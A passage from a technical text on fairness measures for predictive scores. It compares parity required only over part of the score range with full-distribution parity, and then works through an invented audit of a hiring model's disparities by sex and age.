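Three recent proposals restrict the parity requirement. Charpentier and colleagues require equal shares only at chosen points, and Le Nhat and colleagues require equal distributions only above a threshold. He, Huang and colleagues require parity within a range of ranks (*Enforcing Fairness Where It Matters*, 2025, which appeared in 2026 as *Enforcing Fair Predicted Scores on Intervals of Percentiles by Difference-of-Convex Constraints*). For the top 20%, for example, they take the highest-scoring fifth of each group and require the two sets to have the same distribution of scores.

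They argue that fairness matters most for borderline cases. A university will accept its strongest applicants and reject its weakest whatever their exact scores, while a small difference near the admission threshold can change the outcome. They suggest choosing a range that includes the past acceptance rate and, if several do, the one where an unconstrained model is least fair.

These local measures can give very different numbers for the same predictions. In the running example, the top fifth of group A starts at 51.7 and the top fifth of group B at 56.7. Everyone in B's top fifth scores above 56.7, but only 16% of A's top fifth do, so the measure that He and colleagues use is 0.84. The version of the KS distance that Le Nhat and colleagues use is 0.17 for scores of 56.7 and above, because it divides by the whole group instead of its top fifth. A tolerance of 0.1 within the top fifth therefore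 allows a gap of only 2 percentage points in selection rates.

The main argument for local parity is accuracy. Full parity raises the mean squared error of the running example's predictions by 6.25. Parity only above 60 is possible with an increase of about 0.18:

- The top 2.3% of group A move up by 2.5 points, and the top 2.3% of group B move down by 2.5 points.
- Another 4.4% of group B, with scores between 60 and 62.5, move down to 60.
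- Everyone else keeps their score.

The same share of each group then scores above 60, and the distributions above 60 are identical.

But this solution works only for cut-offs of 60 or higher. At a cut-off of 50, the original gap of 38 percentage points remains. At a cut-off of 60, if the institution accepts people with exactly 60, all those members of group B qualify, and the gap is 4.4 percentage points again. In Le Nhat and colleagues' histograms, one group's scores also pile up at the threshold, and the other group's scores also have a gap just below it.

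The case for full parity is strongest when the use of a score may change. A lender that buys a credit score can choose its own cut-off, and a landlord may use the same score for another purpose. A company can also abuse the choice of region by selecting points where its model already does well. Charpentier and colleagues acknowledge that poorly chosen points may hide disparities elsewhere or allow superficial compliance. They recommend disclosing the points, testing alternatives, and checking the tails and subgroups separately.

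Local parity is a reasonable requirement if law or policy fixes the cut-off and nobody reuses the score. Changing a model to achieve parity across the whole distribution can make its predictions less accurate, but measuring the whole distribution doesn't affect them. An auditor should therefore examine all of it even when the rules require parity in only one part.

### A complete audit

All data in this example are invented. An employer's model gives 4,000 job applicants a score from 30 to 80, in steps of ten, and the employer interviews everyone who scores 60 or more. Half the applicants are women, and ages are spread evenly from 20 to 60. The employer has no data on job performance yet.

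Before seeing the scores, the auditor sets two limits for each attribute. Interview rates may differ by at most 10 percentage points, and the lower rate must be at least 80% of the higher one. The auditor also chooses ten-year age bands for the interview rates, exact ages for the correlations, and 90% confidence intervals.

The last column of the raw data shows the average squared distance of age from 40, which is higher when a score goes mainly to the youngest and oldest applicants.

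| Score | Women | Men | Average age | Average of (age − 40)² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 160 | 150 | 40.3 | 198 |
| 40 | 360 | 310 | 40.2 | 170 |
| 50 | 520 | 460 | 40.0 | 140 |
| 60 | 520 | 540 | 39.9 | 120 |
| 70 | 320 | 360 | 39.9 | 100 |
| 80 | 120 | 180 | 39.8 | 85 |

The average score is 54.2 for women and 55.95 for men, a difference of 1.75 points. At the employer's cut-off, 960 of 2,000 women (48%) and 1,080 of 2,000 men (54%) get an interview. This gap of 6 percentage points is the largest at any cut-off, so the Kolmogorov-Smirnov (KS) distance is 0.06. The 5% critical value for groups of this size is 0.043, so the gap is unlikely to be due to chance.

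The scores have only six values, so they need no binning or smoothing. The chi-squared statistic for the table of scores by sex is 22.5, which gives an HGR of √(22.5/4,000) = 0.075. Spearman's coefficient is 0.065 and JSD is 0.004 bits. These values are in the proportions expected from an ordinary small shift, so the measures do not conflict.

The confidence interval for the gap in interview rates is 3.4 to 8.6 points, which is within the 10-point limit. The ratio of the rates is 0.89, with an interval of 0.84 to 0.94, so it also meets the 80% limit. The auditor then checks higher cut-offs. At 70, the ratio is 0.81, and the interval extends down to 0.74. At 80, the ratio is 0.67, with an interval of 0.55 to 0.80.

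Spearman's coefficient between score and age is −0.01, less than one standard error from zero. Splitting applicants at age 40 also gives nearly equal interview rates, 51.5% for the younger half and 50.5% for the older half.

The last column of the raw data shows a pattern that both checks miss. To measure it, the auditor uses (age − 40)² as g. The best f for this g replaces each score with the average of g among people with that score, and the last column lists these averages. Weighted by the number of people at each score, the six averages have a variance of 971. The variance of g among all applicants is 14,222, so the correlation is √(971 / 14,222) ≈ 0.26.

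The auditor chose g after seeing the data, so the noise floor has to allow for that choice. Shuffling the ages and finding the best quadratic g each time gives an average correlation of about 0.04, far below 0.26. Apart from sampling error, 0.26 is a lower bound on HGR, because another g might give a higher correlation.

Interview rates by age band translate this correlation into consequences:

| Age | Applicants | Interviews | Rate |
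|---|---|---|---|
| 20 to 29 | 1,000 | 425 | 42.5% |
| 30 to 39 | 1,000 | 605 | 60.5% |
| 40 to 49 | 1,000 | 597 | 59.7% |
| 50 to 59 | 1,000 | 413 | 41.3% |

The largest gap is 19.2 percentage points, between applicants in their thirties and those in their fifties. Even after a Bonferroni correction for comparing six pairs of age bands, the lower confidence bound is about 14 points, still above the limit. The ratio of the two rates is 0.68.

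**The written finding.** The auditor reports:

> The model's scores depend on both sex and age. At the current cut-off of 60, 48% of women and 54% of men get an interview. This difference is probably not due to chance, but is within both limits. The result does not extend to higher cut-offs, such as 80, where women's rate is only 67% of men's. The difference by age exceeds both limits. About 60% of applicants aged 30 to 49 get an interview, compared with about 42% of younger and older applicants. A rank correlation and a comparison of applicants under and over 40 both miss this pattern, because the youngest and oldest applicants have similarly low scores. Without data on job performance, the audit cannot show whether the scores predict performance equally well at every age. The employer should find out which inputs produce the age pattern before using the model again, and should repeat the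 audit if it changes the cut-off.
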